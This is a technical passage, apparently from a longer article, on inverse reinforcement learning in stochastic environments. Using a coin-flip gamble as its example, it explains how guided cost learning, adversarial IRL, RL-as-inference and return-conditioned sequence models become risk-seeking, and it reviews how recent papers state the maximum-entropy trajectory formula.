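Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced guided cost learning in 2016. It follows the usual gradient, observed feature counts minus expected ones, or the equivalent for a reward computed by a neural network. Finding the expected counts exactly would mean solving the whole planning problem again after every change to the reward. Guided cost learning instead runs a convenient policy, the sampler, and reweights its trajectories. If the sampler produces a trajectory τ with probability q(τ), that trajectory gets the weight

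exp(R(τ)) / q(τ)

so trajectories that the sampler takes too rarely count for more. After each reward update, a few steps of reinforcement learning bring the sampler closer to the behaviour that the new reward predicts.

The exponential in this weight comes from the deterministic formula. Suppose a sampler for the gamble plays safe half the time, so that 100 trajectories contain 50 safe plays, 25 wins and 25 losses. A program with no model of the coin can divide only by the sampler's action probability, which is 0.5 in every case. The weights are then 2 for playing safe, 14.8 for a win and 0.04 for a loss, and the reweighted sample contains 78.5% wins and 0.2% losses. These match the probabilities under Equation 4, even though the program never multiplies by a transition probability, because the sampled outcomes already follow the coin's odds. If the program has a model of the coin and also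 divides by its odds, the trajectory probabilities become proportional to exp(return) alone, which predicts gambling 88% of the time.

A better sampler can't fix this. A win and a loss follow the same action, so their weights differ by a factor of e⁶, or about 400, however often the sampler gambles. To reproduce the causal model, the weight would have to be

exp(R(τ) − total luck) / (product of the sampler's action probabilities)

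where luck is the soft value of the state reached minus its average over possible next states. In the gamble, a win has a return of 2 and luck of 3, and a loss has a return of −4 and luck of −3. Both differences are −1, so wins and losses get equal weight and the predicted probability of gambling falls to 0.27. But calculating luck requires a model of the dynamics or a good estimate of the average next value, and guided cost learning was attractive because it seemed to need neither. When outcomes are certain, luck is zero and the simple weight is correct.

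### Adversarial IRL

Adversarial IRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine published in 2018, trains two models against each other. A discriminator tries to tell the demonstrator's actions from those of a learned policy π, using a learned function f:

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s))

The policy is trained to fool the discriminator, with reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π. Over a whole trajectory, it therefore maximises the expected total of f plus a bonus for the randomness of its choices. Because the policy acts in the real environment, it cannot change the probabilities of an action's outcomes, so this is the causal objective whether or not those outcomes are random.

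If training reaches its ideal end point, the policy matches the demonstrator, the discriminator does no better than chance, and f equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probability. For the causal demonstrator in the gamble, f is −1.31 for gambling and −0.31 for playing safe, regardless of how the coin lands.

The trouble starts when we try to extract a reward. Adversarial IRL does this by giving f a particular structure:

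f = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

Here g should end up as the reward, and h should absorb the value of the future. Gleave and Toyer prove that g recovers the true reward up to a constant if the reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, and chains of states with a common predecessor connect every pair of states. (An ordinary grid fails this last condition unless the agent can stay put, because every move takes it from a white square to a black one or back.)

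With random outcomes, there may be no exact solution. Suppose an agent can choose between the 50% gamble and the 90% gamble in the same state. Their values are −1 and 1.4, so f has to differ by 2.4 between them. But both gambles can lead to the same winning state, and the structured f depends only on s and s', so it gives both winning transitions the same number.

An exact solution can also be wrong. In the original gamble, f has to be −1.31 whether the agent wins or loses, so h must be equal in the two outcome states. The agent has no choices left in those states, so f is zero there, and without discounting g equals h minus a constant. If playing safe is worth 0, winning and losing are therefore both worth −1. Maximising the exact likelihood of Equation 4 gave the same answer, although adversarial IRL doesn't use Equation 4 here.

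| Result for adversarial IRL | Holds with random outcomes? |
|---|---|
| The policy maximises f plus the entropy of its own choices | Yes |
| Potential shaping leaves the causal policy unchanged | Yes |
| At the ideal end point, f is the log of the demonstrator's action probability | Yes |
| Discriminator training follows the gradient of the trajectory likelihood | Not in general |
| Two state rewards with the same causal policy differ only by a constant | Not in general |
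| g equals the true state reward up to a constant | Not in general |

Gleave and Toyer prove the fourth result for undiscounted, deterministic problems in which f is already the log-probability of each action under the current reward. If outcomes are random but f still has that form, the same calculation instead gives half the gradient of the action likelihood, which isn't biased toward lucky outcomes. In practice, f may not have this form during training, and training may not reach the ideal end point.

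Rawat and Rust say that economic applications rarely meet the conditions for recovering the reward. They say one application, to taxi routes in Shanghai, succeeded because the roads are deterministic and because it aimed only to reproduce the observed routes. They also describe a 2026 study of serial fiction readers, which separates current from future rewards by assuming that a reader who quits gets a reward of exactly zero. This assumption helps when rewards depend on actions, but it doesn't make the next episode any more predictable.

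### Reinforcement learning as inference

The same error appears when we know the reward and look for a good policy by conditioning on success, as in Levine's tutorial. Exact inference then changes the probabilities of the coin's outcomes as well as those of the actions.

Levine's remedy is variational inference, which replaces the exact answer with the closest distribution in a family that we choose. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) uses a family that fixes the starting distribution and the dynamics at their true values and lets only the action probabilities vary. The transition probabilities then cancel, as they did for the causal model, and the method again uses an ordinary average over next states. Discounting also becomes safe in this version, because the agent can no longer treat the task as less likely to end than it really is.

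The term "approximate inference" is misleading here. For any policy, the quantities satisfy

log Z = (average return + causal entropy) + KL divergence from the policy's trajectories to the exact answer

In the gamble, log Z is 1.55, but the bracketed term is 0.31 under the best policy. The remaining 1.24 is the KL divergence. In most uses of variational inference, a gap like this measures an error, and a richer family of distributions is an improvement. Here the gap exists because the agent can't control the coin. A richer family that let the dynamics vary could close the gap, but it would bring back the risk-seeking.

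*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that, in this framework, any advance in approximate inference could be applied to reinforcement learning, and that finding a policy and inferring a reward are two queries in the same model. A new, more accurate inference method could therefore make both the policy and the inferred reward worse if it doesn't hold the dynamics fixed.

### Asking a sequence model for a high return

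Other methods condition on success without calculating values. A sequence model such as the Decision Transformer learns from recorded trajectories to predict each action, given what came before and the return that followed. To act, it receives a high target return and picks the actions that usually came before such returns.

Suppose the records contain 500 safe plays and 500 gambles, about half of which win. Every trajectory with a return of 2 is a gamble, so a model with a target of 2 always gambles. It earns −1 on average, worse than the −0.5 in the records. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. A larger penalty for losing wouldn't either, because the losing trajectories have a different return and don't affect the model's choice when the target is 2.

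*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) illustrates the failure with a gambling task that has three actions. One always gives a reward of 1 and is the best choice, while the other two give random rewards. Decision Transformers and other return-conditioned methods fail at this task even with infinite data. In general, the actions they copy can be arbitrarily bad. The paper shows that these methods can reliably achieve only goals that don't depend on the environment's randomness.

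This suggests replacing each trajectory's return with a number that doesn't depend on luck, such as the average return of all trajectories with the same decisions. In our records, every gamble then gets the label −1, including the wins. The highest label is 0, and a model given 0 as its target chooses the safe action. Grouping trajectories is harder in longer tasks, because later decisions can depend on earlier luck.

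*Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes return conditioning and a simpler related method that imitates only the trajectories with the highest returns. Keeping the top 25% of our records would again leave only winning gambles. The textbook also describes a method that avoids this problem by weighting each action by its advantage, the amount by which its expected return exceeds the average for that state. Because the expected return includes losses as well as wins, the advantage is −0.5 for gambling and +0.5 for playing safe, so the training favours playing safe.

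### How recent texts state the formula

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) use exp(return) without transition probabilities in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*. Their method takes demonstrations from people with different preferences, sorts them into groups, and infers each group's preferences and the states that everyone must avoid. They define the problem for general transition probabilities. The formula fails when outcomes are random, but it is correct in their tests, which use a grid that they describe as deterministic. On a five-by-five grid, the method's mean squared error in the constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods.

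Weighting trajectories by exp(return) alone would be a mistake in cancer treatment, which Shah and colleagues propose as a future application. They note that patients respond differently to the same therapy. Unless the recorded state determines the response, the formula gives a cure the same weight whether the treatment works for 1% of patients or 99%.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* is more clearly wrong, because it recommends Equation 4 specifically for stochastic environments without warning about risk-seeking. A student who applied the equation to the fair gamble would conclude that winning and losing are worth the same.

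Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, also multiply exp(return) by transition probabilities. Their agent practises reaching goals it picks itself, then infers a demonstrator's goal from a single demonstration. They assume the demonstrator maximises its expected reward plus the entropy of its choices, which is the causal model, but they give Equation 4 as the resulting distribution over trajectories, and that is right only if outcomes are certain.

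Wantlin and colleagues' experiments use simulated robot arms, a four-legged robot and a point moving through mazes. They don't say whether these environments are deterministic, although physics simulators of this kind usually add no noise after the starting state. Their theory also covers random outcomes. To prove that a rival method can fail, they use an example with two states, in which one action moves the agent to the second state half the time. Once there, the agent stays. Suppose the agent has two steps, and each action earns 10 times its probability of leading to the second state. Under Equation 4, the agent's first attempt succeeds 99.3% of the time.

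The algorithm mostly avoids this error. It generates its training data by running the learned policy in the simulator, where outcomes occur at their true rates, and trains a network to predict which goal the policy was pursuing. Wantlin and colleagues also argue that this prediction can combine a separate contribution from each state and action. They derive this from Equation 4, which is wrong when actions have random outcomes, but the result also holds for the causal model. This is because the transition probabilities are the same for every goal, so they cancel in Bayes' rule and leave a product of action probabilities.

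Rawat and Rust name the risk-seeking bias in a footnote to their survey, and attribute it to the 2008 method maximising the entropy of whole trajectories, which includes the randomness of the environment. Their warning is correct, but their explanation describes a bonus for random outcomes, which Equation 4 never included. The bias comes instead from the assumption that the agent can choose among those outcomes.

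### A test for readers

In a random environment, whether a method carries the assumption depends on how it values an action from the possible next states. A method that takes the ordinary average of V(s'), the value of the next state, assumes the agent cannot change the odds. A method that averages exp V(s') and then takes the logarithm models an agent that likes risk or can influence its luck. Some papers give only a formula for whole trajectories. Their methods carry the assumption if a single normalizing constant Z covers different outcomes of the same action, because a higher reward then makes an outcome more probable, as if the agent could choose it.
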